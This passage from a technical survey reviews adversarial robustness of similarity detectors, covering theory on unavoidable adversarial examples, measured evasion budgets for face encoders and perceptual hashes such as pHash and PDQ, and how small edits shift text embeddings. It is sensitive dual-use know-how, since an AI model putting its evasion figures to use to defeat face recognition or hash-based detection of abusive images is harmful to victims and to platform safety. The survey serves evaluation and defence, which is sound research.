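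Wu and colleagues say that deep networks are not Lipschitz continuous, which would make L infinite. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks: every feed-forward network made of standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite constant. That constant can still be too large for a useful guarantee. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a bound on L and takes little computation. If each of 50 layers can double a change, the product is about 10¹⁵, and the guarantee for an exact copy only covers changes with a norm up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Changing a single value of an 8-bit image by one grey level has a norm of 0.0039. The guarantee covers that change only if L is below about 160.

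The product of the layers' constants greatly overestimates L, because it assumes that each layer's output changes in exactly the way the next layer amplifies most. Even the true L covers images that look like static, where the encoder may be much steeper than on any photograph. Scaling the embedding to length one makes this worse, because a tiny movement can completely change the direction of a very short unscaled vector. Applying the constant to the unscaled vector avoids that problem. Brau and colleagues point out that a better estimate of L would not make the network less sensitive, since ordinary training does nothing to keep its response small. The two ways around this are to build the network to have a small constant or to average the encoder over random noise.

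### Are small budgets unavoidable?

Several theorists have argued that, in high dimensions, most inputs to any accurate system lie very close to one it gets wrong. If that held for similarity detectors, better encoders could do little to prevent evasion through small changes.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), studied the toy problem of deciding whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They proved that if a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal curve. With n = 500 and 1% errors, that is 0.10, while two random points on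 the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The distance is small even if all the errors lie in one cap, because a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and almost every point lies near the equator. Doubling the distance requires reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

One network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart made no error on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. The theorem applies only to networks that make some errors. A simpler network, with enough training data, learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that it got wrong). *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres that needs only a modest amount of data.

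Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, but random noise has a known distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the corresponding inequality for Gaussian noise, which also applies to detectors. Suppose noisy copies of one 512 × 512 photograph are made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, the most that Sun and colleagues include among everyday transformations. If the detector misses 1% of these copies, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.04 × 2.33 = 0.093 of an image it misses. The noise itself has a norm of about 35. For the typical noisy copy to be at least 1 away from such an image, the miss rate would have to be below one in 10¹³⁷, which no test with random noise could establish.

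That bound applies to the noisy copies, though, and the clean photograph may be much safer. A crude detector could compare raw pixels and flag anything within a set ℓ2 distance of the reference. With the cut-off just above 35, it would miss 1% of the noisy copies, and all the others would be very close to the cut-off. An exact copy would still need a change of norm 35 to evade it. With a cut-off of 50, an exact copy would need a change of norm 50, and practically no noisy copy would be missed. So it is certainly possible to build a detector that only a large ℓ2 change can evade. This one fails when the picture is shifted or cropped, however, and it remains open whether an encoder can tolerate crops and still respond weakly to every small change.

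Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier make errors. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each input value. If the classifier assigns a class no more than half of the cube, then a random image of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

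1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, which equals 1 if the class fills the cube evenly. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3% for any number of pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 2π in the printed theorem's exponent as a typo.

The result depends heavily on U. A class that fills the cube evenly consists of static, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and real classes occupy a minute part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledged this and used an example to show that dimension alone does not cause the vulnerability. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the unavoidable ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of b, so the change per pixel stays the same. They attributed the vulnerability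 to the complexity of the images instead. Small colour photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of inputs.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Such a classifier does exist if the classes are also far enough apart, but the proof gives no general way to find it. In one of their examples, a class is concentrated around a point on a sphere and its density has no upper limit, which makes Shafahi's bound vacuous. The robust classifier in that example is a threshold on the cosine similarity to that point.

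Shafahi's theorem implies very little about a detector, because the detector's "class" is the set of altered copies of a single picture, which is far more concentrated than a class such as "pizza". However, one way around the theorem that Shafahi and colleagues discuss, letting a classifier answer "don't know" outside the regions it recognises, doesn't help a detector, because its equivalent answer, "no match", is the one the attacker wants.

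Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption on three image collections, each reduced to several sizes. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and found that the box's volume fell at least exponentially as the number of inputs grew. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, Shafahi's bound with the average volume guarantees nothing until the change reaches about 194 grey levels, enough to destroy any picture. Their attack needed a change of less than seven levels for 90% of the images, even on the most robust model. (The volumes may be too small, because the study added flipped, rotated and cropped versions of the same photographs to each class.) The theorem therefore doesn't explain why such small changes are enough to attack real images.

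The attacks did become cheaper with size. At each size the study attacked 16 models per collection, including some trained to resist attacks. For the most robust model each time, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Converting the results to grey levels and ℓ2 norms gives a more mixed picture:

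| Images | Grey levels, 64 × 64 | Grey levels, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 norm, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 norm, 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| AI-generated pictures, by generator | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

For larger images, the change per value shrank but the total ℓ2 norm of the change grew, so whether they are easier to attack depends on which measure is used. The norm grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if only the number of pixels had mattered, as with the enlarged digits.

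Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the images or from the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the networks as the source, proving that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth. But training changes the weights, so the proof doesn't establish whether trained encoders must have them too.

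## Measured budgets for face recognition and image matching

On undefended face encoders, the smallest successful changes found are typically less than one grey level per value. Picture hashes, which are older and much simpler, withstand larger changes. For one of these hashes, the minimum change needed is known to within a factor of about two.

### Fifteen face encoders

RobFR covers 15 face encoders that were not trained to resist attacks. Yang and colleagues set each encoder's threshold using Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They chose the threshold that best separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and every encoder then classified at least 98.2% of the pairs correctly. They cropped each face to 112 × 112 pixels and searched for the smallest change that would make the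 encoder classify a same-person pair as different people.

Although ArcFace's threshold, a cosine of 0.284, lets embeddings up to 73.5° apart match, the median change needed to break a match was only 0.79 grey levels (root-mean-square), an ℓ2 norm of 0.60 on a crop of this size. Changing 62% of the pixel values by one level each would give the same root-mean-square change.

Part of the explanation is that each pair is two different photographs of one person, so the query's embedding already differs from the reference's. If a typical pair starts 45° apart (an assumed figure), the embedding only has to turn another 28.5° to cross the threshold. The rest comes from the encoder's sensitivity, since at that rate a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 would turn the embedding by about 47°.

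The table gives the medians for seven of the encoders, in grey levels. The ℓ2 columns come from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's optimisation attack, the strongest the team tried. The ℓ∞ column comes from an attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

| Encoder | Cosine threshold | Weights (millions) | Evasion, ℓ2 | Impersonation, ℓ2 | Evasion, ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 0.42 | 27.9 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
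| SphereFace | 0.35 | 28.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| MobileNet | 0.16 | 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| ArcFace | 0.28 | 43.8 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.53 |
| ResNet50 | 0.19 | 40.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.22 | 43.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.78 |

For ℓ2 evasion, all 15 encoders fall between 0.54 and 0.85, with FaceNet and CosFace-IR at the two extremes. Training on attacked images raised the medians to roughly two grey levels. These upper bounds depend on the attack. A single gradient step gave ℓ2 medians 28% to 94% larger than the optimisation attack did, depending on the encoder. For ResNet50, the median was 1.53 grey levels with the single step, compared with 0.79 with the optimisation attack.

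Under the repeated-step attack, the ℓ∞ budget was between 1.8 and 2.0 times the ℓ2 budget on every encoder. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the ratio would be about 1.25, so the encoders' sensitivity is probably concentrated in parts of the face. Maps of the regions each encoder relies on fit this explanation. They mostly highlight the eyes and nose, though the emphasis varies between encoders.

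Yang and colleagues conclude that an encoder's architecture matters more for robustness than its loss function, the formula that training minimises. Their evasion figures support this modestly. Five encoders with the same architecture and different losses had ℓ2 medians from 0.70 to 0.85. Eight with the same loss and different architectures ranged from 0.59 to 0.85, and the two largest networks had the highest medians. But size isn't a reliable guide, since FaceNet has 28 million weights and the lowest median of all. The conclusion doesn't hold for impersonation, where the loss changed the median by a factor of 1.45 and the architecture by a factor of 1.41.

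The loss functions known for high accuracy on ordinary photographs added little robustness. Among the five encoders with the same architecture, the median ℓ2 change needed for evasion was 0.81 with the ArcFace loss and 0.85 with the CosFace loss, compared with 0.78 with the plain softmax loss.

### Why impersonation can take a smaller change than evasion

In Yang and colleagues' white-box tests with the optimisation attack, impersonation (matching a particular stranger) needed a smaller median change than evasion (no longer matching oneself) on 14 of the 15 encoders, all except FaceNet. This contradicts their stated finding that impersonation is harder, which is also what one would expect.

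The wide caps explain most of this. If photographs of two unrelated people have embeddings at right angles, then with ArcFace's threshold an impersonator has to turn the embedding by only 16.5° to enter the victim's cap, less than the 28.5° assumed above for evasion. A lower cosine threshold widens the cap, which makes impersonation easier and evasion harder. The measurements mostly follow this pattern. For the six encoders with the lowest thresholds (cosines of 0.16 to 0.22), impersonation needed 63% to 71% of the evasion budget. For four encoders with thresholds of 0.34 to 0.42, it needed 89% to 113%. AM-IR, the encoder with the highest threshold, is an exception at 66%.

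A comparison of the two tasks depends heavily on the threshold. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) re-evaluates tools that alter photographs to protect people from face recognition. It finds that thresholds taken from earlier work bias results for the two tasks in opposite directions.

The same paper cites evidence that, without access to the target encoder, a successful impersonation doesn't guarantee a successful evasion. For example, if two reference embeddings are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them is 45° from each and matches both at ArcFace's threshold, so the altered photograph passes for the stranger and still identifies its owner. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports that privacy tools designed for impersonation gave only weak protection when judged by whether they prevented a match with the real person. Impersonation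 rates, which many papers on facial privacy report, are therefore a poor substitute for an evasion budget.

### Changes computed on a different encoder

To test attackers without access to the target encoder, Yang and colleagues computed changes on each of their 15 encoders and tried them on the other 14. They allowed an ℓ∞ change of up to 8 grey levels, about five times the white-box median for ArcFace.

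Changes transferred best between encoders with related architectures, and they also transferred between several encoders trained with similar losses. Small networks such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet were easy to attack. Changes computed on FaceNet transferred worst, although white-box attacks on FaceNet needed the smallest ℓ2 change, so an encoder can be very sensitive to patterns that hardly affect other encoders.

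The team also submitted altered photographs to two commercial services whose encoders they knew nothing about. Microsoft's service failed on 76.7% of the evasion attempts and 65.0% of the impersonation attempts. Tencent's was more resistant, though not enough for the team to call it reliable. The team found impersonation harder than evasion in these tests.

Those tests date from 2020. *Adv-TGD* (2026) gives more recent figures for impersonation with three substitute encoders and a fourth as the target. An older noise-based method, TI-DIM, succeeded 41% of the time on average across four face encoders and two collections of portraits, compared with 4% for unaltered photographs. Success rates for each pairing of encoder and collection ranged from 13% (FaceNet) to 64% (IRSE50). Old transfer attacks therefore still work on these encoders, but the success rates were measured at only one setting,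 so they don't give the minimum change needed.

*FACESEC*, a test framework by Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), separates an attacker's knowledge of the encoder's architecture from knowledge of its training data. The main experiments used networks that sort photographs into 100 known people, so they don't test a similarity threshold. With whole-image noise of up to 8 grey levels, an attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data succeeded against 81% to 87% of photographs on four of the five networks, and 40% on the fifth, VGGFace. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate on VGGFace to 93%, while knowing only the training data raised it to 51%.

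Tong and colleagues also attacked five encoders that used a similarity threshold, set so that one unrelated pair in 1,000 would match. They conclude that such systems are more vulnerable than classifiers. For two of the five, VGGFace and FaceNet, this held for most of the changes they tried, but whole-image noise succeeded less often than it did against the classifier versions (26% versus 40% for VGGFace, and 55% versus 83% for FaceNet). With 100 test photographs, each rate could easily be off by several percentage points.

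In all of these face experiments, the researchers cropped and aligned the face before attacking it, but a real system receives a whole photograph and crops it itself. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* points out that a slight shift in the system's crop damages a change computed for one exact crop, but can make a change computed for the whole photograph more effective. The white-box budget of 0.79 grey levels assumes that the altered crop reaches the encoder intact.

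### One change for many photographs

The attacks so far compute a separate change for each photograph, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many. Tong and colleagues computed patterns shared by batches of 1, 5, 10 or 20 photographs and tested them on their five classifiers, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of the network. They compared whole-image noise with a coloured grid on a face mask, which an attacker could print and wear. The table gives the range of success rates over the five networks.

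| Photographs sharing the change | Whole-image noise, up to 8 grey levels | Face mask, any colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94–100% | 99–100% |
| 5 | 80–100% | 92–100% |
| 10 | 24–80% | 81–100% |
| 20 | 3–21% | 56–91% |

(The printed mask results for two of the networks, ArcFace18 and ArcFace101, are identical in all four rows, so one set may be a copying error.)

Faint noise loses most of its effect when one pattern has to work on 20 photographs, presumably because each photograph is most sensitive to a different pattern and a small budget can't cover them all. The mask covers a limited area but can change that area completely. Even these figures may overstate the attacker's success, since the team tested each pattern on the same photographs they used to compute it, and a reusable pattern would have to work on new ones.

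### Perceptual hashes

Jain and colleagues measured evasion for five hand-designed hashes. pHash, aHash and dHash reduce a picture to 64 bits, PDQ reduces it to 256 bits, and a continuous version of pHash reduces it to 64 real numbers. The team put 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into a database and attacked 1,000 of them. They repeated this ten times, for 10,000 attacks on each hash at each threshold. Each attack started from an exact copy of the reference, unlike in the face experiments.

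Every attack succeeded except on one picture under aHash. The change needed to evade detection rose slowly with the threshold. Even at the loosest thresholds, most pictures needed a root-mean-square change of no more than 0.10, or 25.5 grey levels. To estimate how many unrelated pictures these thresholds would flag, the team ran 500,000 of them through each detector and scaled the results to the 4.5 billion images that people shared on WhatsApp each day in 2017.

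| Hash | Thresholds tested | Images wrongly flagged per day | Evasions within 25.5 grey levels, loosest threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pHash, continuous | distance of 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 | 18 million, 179 million, 660 million | 100% |
| pHash | 6, 10, 14 of 64 bits | 2 million, 104 million, 3.3 billion | 83.5% |
| aHash | 3, 5, 7 of 64 bits | 175 million, 496 million, 1.1 billion | 86.8% |
| dHash | 4, 9, 12 of 64 bits | 3 million, 106 million, 796 million | 95.3% |
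| PDQ | 70, 85, 90 of 256 bits | 1 million, 130 million, 1.6 billion | 73.4% |

The paper's headline estimate of more than a billion wrongly flagged images a day holds for only three of the five hashes, at the loosest threshold. The other two would flag hundreds of millions, which is hardly more usable. At the strictest thresholds, the estimates are probably too low for a real service because they assume 100,000 references, whereas the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children reported a database of 47.2 million.

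A model that assumes evenly spread hashes can greatly underestimate PDQ's false matches. If the hashes were random strings with half of their bits set, a threshold of 90 bits would flag about 15% of innocent pictures against 100,000 references, fairly close to the measured figure of about 36%. At 70 bits, the model predicts about two in 100 million, but the measured rate is about two in 10,000, ten thousand times as high, so nearly all of the false matches at strict thresholds come from photographs that resemble each other.

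Jain and colleagues describe most of the successful changes as imperceptible. They base this on example pictures and on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, and report no test with human viewers. Independent noise of 25 grey levels would be easy to see on a clear sky, but their changes are smoother. The subject stays recognisable in the examples, which is what matters to someone trying to re-upload a picture.

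### A hash whose minimum is almost known

The minimum change needed to cross a threshold can be calculated for continuous pHash. The hash shrinks a picture to 32 × 32 grey pixels, uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite it as a sum of wave patterns, and keeps the strengths of 64 coarse patterns. Because these patterns are at right angles to each other and have length one, a change δ to the small picture can't move the hash by more than ‖δ‖. Crossing a threshold T therefore requires ‖δ‖ to be at least T. At the loosest threshold, 1.6, the minimum is 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or 12.8 grey levels. At a threshold of 0.6, it is 4.8 grey levels.

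Sixty-four of the singular values equal 1 and the rest are zero. This is the even case, which gives a directed attacker the smallest advantage. At the 32 × 32 stage, random noise needs to be only about four times as large as the best change, but shrinking a full-size photograph to that size averages out most random noise first.

Jain and colleagues tested how close an attack could come to this lower bound by attacking 1,000 pictures at the 32 × 32 stage. Their attacker could compute the hash of any picture but didn't use its formula. In 96% of cases the change was no more than twice the lower bound. On full photographs at the same threshold, the successful changes ranged from 0.050 to 0.082 per value, or 13 to 21 grey levels. The gap between the proven bound and the changes an attack needs is therefore small for this hash, whereas it was a factor of 600 for the defended hashes of Sun and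 colleagues.

Continuous pHash, a simple linear hash, thus provably withstands small changes that ArcFace doesn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ArcFace has to match different photographs of a person, while continuous pHash only has to match copies of an image. Matching photographs despite a new pose or new lighting is much harder, and the encoders that do it have so far been far more sensitive to small, well-chosen changes.

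### Can the platform store the altered versions?

A platform can add altered pictures it has seen to its database. Jain and colleagues tested how varied the successful changes are by making 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. Most of these versions needed a change of up to 0.15, or 38 grey levels, which is somewhat more than a single evasion needed. The hashes of two versions of the same picture typically differed by about the threshold distance. They concluded that adding altered versions to the database wouldn't stop the attack.

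The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A stored version catches every new version within the threshold distance, so if most distances between versions are close to the threshold, a few dozen stored versions might catch a large share of new ones. The evidence would be stronger if the versions were about 1.4 thresholds apart, as they would be with the continuous hash if the changes were in unrelated directions. The experiment didn't test a detector with an enlarged database, so it doesn't show how many new versions such a detector would catch or how many extra false matches it would produce.

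Waiting until a user has several matches before acting helps little. In the team's model, every user sends 1,000 images, and 100 of an offender's images are altered illegal pictures. The detector flags the altered pictures about as often as innocent ones, so offenders and other users are similarly likely to reach any given number of matches.

### Do PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hold up?

Other studies of perceptual hashes disagree about how serious the problem is. Hao, Luo and colleagues generated pictures whose hashes lie far from the original's to defeat image search based on perceptual hashes (*It's Not What It Looks Like*). Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Squint Hard Enough* that existing perceptual hashes would probably not withstand attacks when the scanning runs on users' own devices.

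Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They found Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a neural network, all significantly robust. An earlier version, *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* (2024), specifies that the attacker sees only the hash's outputs and has realistic limits on both distortion and the number of queries. It attributes the resilience to random variations in the hashes.

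Much of the disagreement is probably about those limits. Jain and colleagues let the attacker compute unlimited hashes and count a change of 25 grey levels as acceptable. A tighter limit on either would turn some of their successes into failures, even though the hash is the same. Unlimited hashing is much less realistic if the software runs only on the platform's servers. The acceptable distortion depends on what the attacker wants the picture for, and an uploader who only needs the subject to be recognisable can accept a lot.

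*Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents perturbations at several levels of detail as a unified attack on perceptual hashing, and also discusses countermeasures. The 2024 result for the three hashes therefore needs checking against newer attacks.

### Changes that keep the person the same

Pixel norms exclude most of the ways in which a face changes in ordinary life. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, measured changes in five attributes instead: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They used StyleGAN, a network that generates portraits from lists of numbers, and moved those numbers in directions known to alter each attribute. After looking at many generated faces, they set a limit for each attribute within which the face still seemed to belong to the same person. The size of a combined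 change is

√( (δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² )

where δᵢ is the change in attribute i and εᵢ is its limit. A change of size 1 or less should preserve identity.

The team attacked 5,000 generated faces from a set of 100,000. In one search, they looked for the smallest change that would make an encoder match each face to a different person in the set. They found such a change for every face, but it stayed within the identity-preserving limit for only 3 faces with ArcFace, and for 10 and 13 with two versions of FaceNet.

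ArcFace is more vulnerable to such changes than the 3 out of 5,000 suggests. A second attack, which searched within the limit for the most damaging change, reduced ArcFace's accuracy to 84.9%, so it failed on about 750 of the 5,000 faces. Accuracy for the two FaceNets was 76.9% and 71.0%. The first search therefore missed nearly all of the small changes that cause failures. One likely reason is that it targeted only ten other people for each face, because trying all 100,000 would have taken too long.

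Relaxing the limit also changes the ranking of the encoders. ArcFace was the most accurate at a quarter of the limit (98.3%) but the least accurate at eight times the limit (4.1%, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the FaceNets). However, changes that large may turn the face into someone else's, in which case not recognising it is the correct result.

These results don't apply directly to a detector with a threshold. In this experiment, the altered face only had to be closer to some other face than to its own original, which gets easier as the set grows. Accuracy fell from around 85% with 5,000 people to around 70% with a million. A detector with a fixed threshold can miss an altered face whose nearest match is still its original, and it can recognise one that has moved closer to a stranger's face.

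Pérez and colleagues also tried to prove that no change within the limit would succeed, but could do so for very few faces. They conclude from this that stronger attacks could fool the encoders, but a failed proof doesn't show that a successful change exists.

### Why the verdict depends on the norm

ArcFace fails after a change of 0.79 grey levels on a typical pair, yet recognises 85% of faces after the worst change in pose, age and glasses that an attack could find. The results differ because the pixel attacker has far more freedom, and can search 37,632 dimensions for a pattern to which the encoder is extremely sensitive. The semantic attacker has only five dimensions, all of which varied in the encoder's training data. If those five were random directions in pixel space, this attacker would need a change about 87 times as large, or nearly 70 grey levels, by the rule of Fawzi and colleagues.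 They aren't random, or even straight lines in pixel space, so the figure is only a rough guide. Turning the head changes the pixels far more than a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget allows, so a test with such a budget would never include it.

Accessories, the third case, can change a small area by any amount, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8 grey levels rules them out, even though a person can easily wear them in front of a camera. In the threshold tests of Tong and colleagues, where the attacker knew nothing about the target, faint noise over the whole picture evaded VGGFace 26% of the time and FaceNet 55%. Patterned eyeglass frames evaded VGGFace 79% of the time and FaceNet 54%. A defender who tested only one of these attacks would therefore choose a different model depending on which one they tested.

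## Text: budgets counted in characters, words and rewritten sentences

The smallest edit to a text is one character, but even that may not be a small change to the encoder's input. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder starts from one vector per token. A one-letter typo can make the tokeniser split a common word into several pieces, so the encoder starts from three or four new vectors instead of the original one.

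Changing only the capital letters in a text can be enough to prevent a match. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well encoders match edited versions of a false claim with the fact-check that addresses it. Encoders whose tokenisers distinguish "apple" from "Apple" did significantly worse when the capitals changed, while those that ignore case lost little or nothing.

An attacker can still compute a gradient for the token vectors, but a step along it ends at a vector that belongs to no token, so he has to try real edits and measure their effects. Because text is discrete, it is also easy to test every possible edit when the budget is very small. A text of 1,000 characters drawn from 95 printable ones has 94,000 versions with a single substitution. A computer can run all of them through the encoder, and if none falls below the threshold, the minimum perturbation is more than one substitution.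 With two substitutions there are 4.4 billion versions, and testing them all soon becomes impractical as the number of substitutions grows.

### Counting edits and checking the meaning

A character budget limits the edit distance. A word budget limits how many words the attacker may replace, delete or insert, usually as a share of the text. An appended-text budget leaves the original unchanged and limits the length of the added text relative to it. A paraphrase budget has no natural unit, because a faithful rewrite may keep almost none of the original words. Researchers usually report the share of words that differ or the setting of the rewriting program.

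Many studies edit text at random. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for example, replaces each character, word or token independently with a fixed probability. Percentages at different levels aren't directly comparable. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, about 23% of five-letter words will contain at least one changed letter. Random edits are also a poor guide to the minimum needed to cross the threshold, since an attacker who chooses which edits to make may need far fewer.

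None of these counts shows whether the meaning has survived, so an evasion test needs a separate check by human readers or a second model. The check can't use the detector's own encoder. If it requires an altered text to keep a cosine of at least 0.9 with the original, no altered version of an exact copy can pass the check and also fall below a detection threshold of 0.80.

### An encoder that averages token vectors

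A simple encoder illustrates what a word budget can guarantee. It gives every token a fixed vector of length one and averages these vectors. Suppose a text has n = 200 tokens and their average has length 0.7. The query starts at a similarity of 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80, so the embedding must turn by at least 18.7°. To leave the cone of embeddings that count as a match, the average must therefore move by at least 0.7 × sin 18.7°, or 0.224.

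Replacing one token moves the average by at most 2/200 = 0.01, and only if the new vector points exactly opposite to the old one. The number of replaced tokens, k, must therefore satisfy

k ≥ 0.224 / 0.01 = 22.4

so the attacker has to replace at least 23 tokens, or 11.5% of the text. This is a true lower bound for such an encoder, but a loose one. If the vocabulary happened to contain a token pointing exactly along the shortest way out, and he put it in place of average tokens, he would need 37. If he replaced part of the text with unrelated material (an average of the same length, at right angles to both the text and the reference), he would need 79.

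Appending text is easier to calculate. Let the query be an exact copy, and add k tokens whose average is again 0.7 long and at right angles to that of the original. The two parts contribute in proportion to their lengths, and the similarity becomes

n / √(n² + k²)

It falls from 1 to 0.80 when k is 75% of n, which is 150 tokens for this text. A threshold of 0.95 needs only 33%, and one of 0.60 needs 133%. For the query that starts at 0.95 and has to reach 0.80, the added text must be 64% as long as the original. That is the figure found earlier for a vector in a random direction, because unrelated text is effectively a random direction. (Real embeddings crowd together, so unrelated text is rarely at a full right angle and the attacker needs somewhat more of it.)

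Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted Lorem ipsum, the nonsense Latin that designers use as filler, into documents from five collections. They give these average similarities between the old and new embeddings when the filler made up 20% of the total:

| How the encoder represents word positions | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
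| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotations (RoPE) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Distance penalties (ALiBi) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

If "total" means the finished text, the filler was 25% as long as the original, and the formula predicts a similarity of 0.970 wherever the filler is placed. For the first two groups, that prediction is almost right when the filler is at the end of a document and badly wrong when it is at the start. An averaging encoder would need filler 53% and 70% as long as the original to bring the similarity down to 0.885 and 0.819.

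Some of the difference may come from how the experiment handled long documents. When a text exceeded the encoder's limit, Lee and colleagues cut it from the end, which could remove filler placed there. Filler at the start would instead push out the last part of the original. But a second experiment suggests that neither this cutting nor writers' habit of putting important things first fully explains the bias. Lee and colleagues expressed each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentence embeddings, and early sentences got more weight even after the team shuffled the sentences.

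Those weighted sums also show how well the averaging picture holds for real encoders. On average they accounted for 87.6% of the variance in the document's embedding, which leaves an angle of roughly 21° between the sum and the embedding itself. That fit is good enough for many purposes but useless for bounding evasion, because the angle is larger than the 18.7° the attacker needs.

The minimum of 23 tokens fails for a more basic reason, which is that it assumes replacing one token changes only one of the 200 vectors. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current text encoders, each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so one replacement can change all 200 before the encoder averages them. The arithmetic therefore can't rule out evasion with a single token. Ruling it out requires tests on the particular encoder or a limit on how much one replacement can change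 its output.

### How far ordinary edits turn an embedding

*Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports the average similarity across 3,500 sentence pairs after each of seven kinds of edit, using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used encoder. The angles in the last column are calculated from the similarities.

| Edit | Characters changed | Similarity | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punctuation | 1.1 | 0.983 | 11° |
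| British or American spelling | 1.2 | 0.956 | 17° |
| Contraction ("can't") | 2.5 | 0.895 | 26° |
| Abbreviation ("Dr.") | 7.2 | 0.894 | 27° |
| Word ending | 1.0 | 0.881 | 28° |
| Synonym | 5.9 | 0.828 | 34° |
| Typo | 1.0 | 0.775 | 39° |

Four of these edits change about one character each, yet they turn the embedding by 11° to 39°. A typo turns it further than a synonym does, even though any reader would immediately recognize the original word. Edit distance is therefore a very poor predictor of how far the embedding turns.

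Whether such an edit evades a detector depends on the threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports default thresholds from published software: 0.95 in a LangChain filter that removes redundant documents and 0.80 in a LlamaIndex component that decides whether an answer is correct. With this encoder, the average typo would evade both. At 0.95, only the punctuation and spelling changes would, on average, still match.

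These sentences are very short, though. The printed examples have three or four words, so one damaged word is a large part of the sentence. A single typo would normally matter much less in a long document, and the figures don't measure how many typos would be needed there.

Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, altered between 10% and 90% of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in 3,000 short English sentences and compared several encoders. When they replaced 90% with synonyms, the average similarity was still 0.79 for BERT and 0.81 for SimCSE. Deleting the same share lowered the average to 0.53 for BERT, 0.67 for SimCSE and 0.26 for Sentence-BERT.

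So a word-by-word rewrite of almost the entire sentence just about reaches a threshold of 0.80. That sounds robust until one looks at the other measurement. Heydari and colleagues also asked whether each altered sentence was closer to its own original than to any of the other 2,999. After the synonym replacement BERT passed this test for only about 46% of sentences, and SimCSE for 84%. A BERT similarity of 0.79 is evidently nothing special. A threshold low enough to catch these rewrites would match a great many unrelated sentences too. (The synonyms came at random from a dictionary database, and the team acknowledges that heavy replacement may change the meaning.)

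An example from Yüksel, in *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, shows the same for sentence-T5. The reference is an instruction to turn a text into a sea shanty. Yüksel lists cubed cosines, so the values here are their cube roots. Replacing "convert" with "transform" gives 0.990, and leaving out "sea" gives 0.966. The vague instruction "Improve this text" still gets 0.846, so all three would match at a threshold of 0.80.

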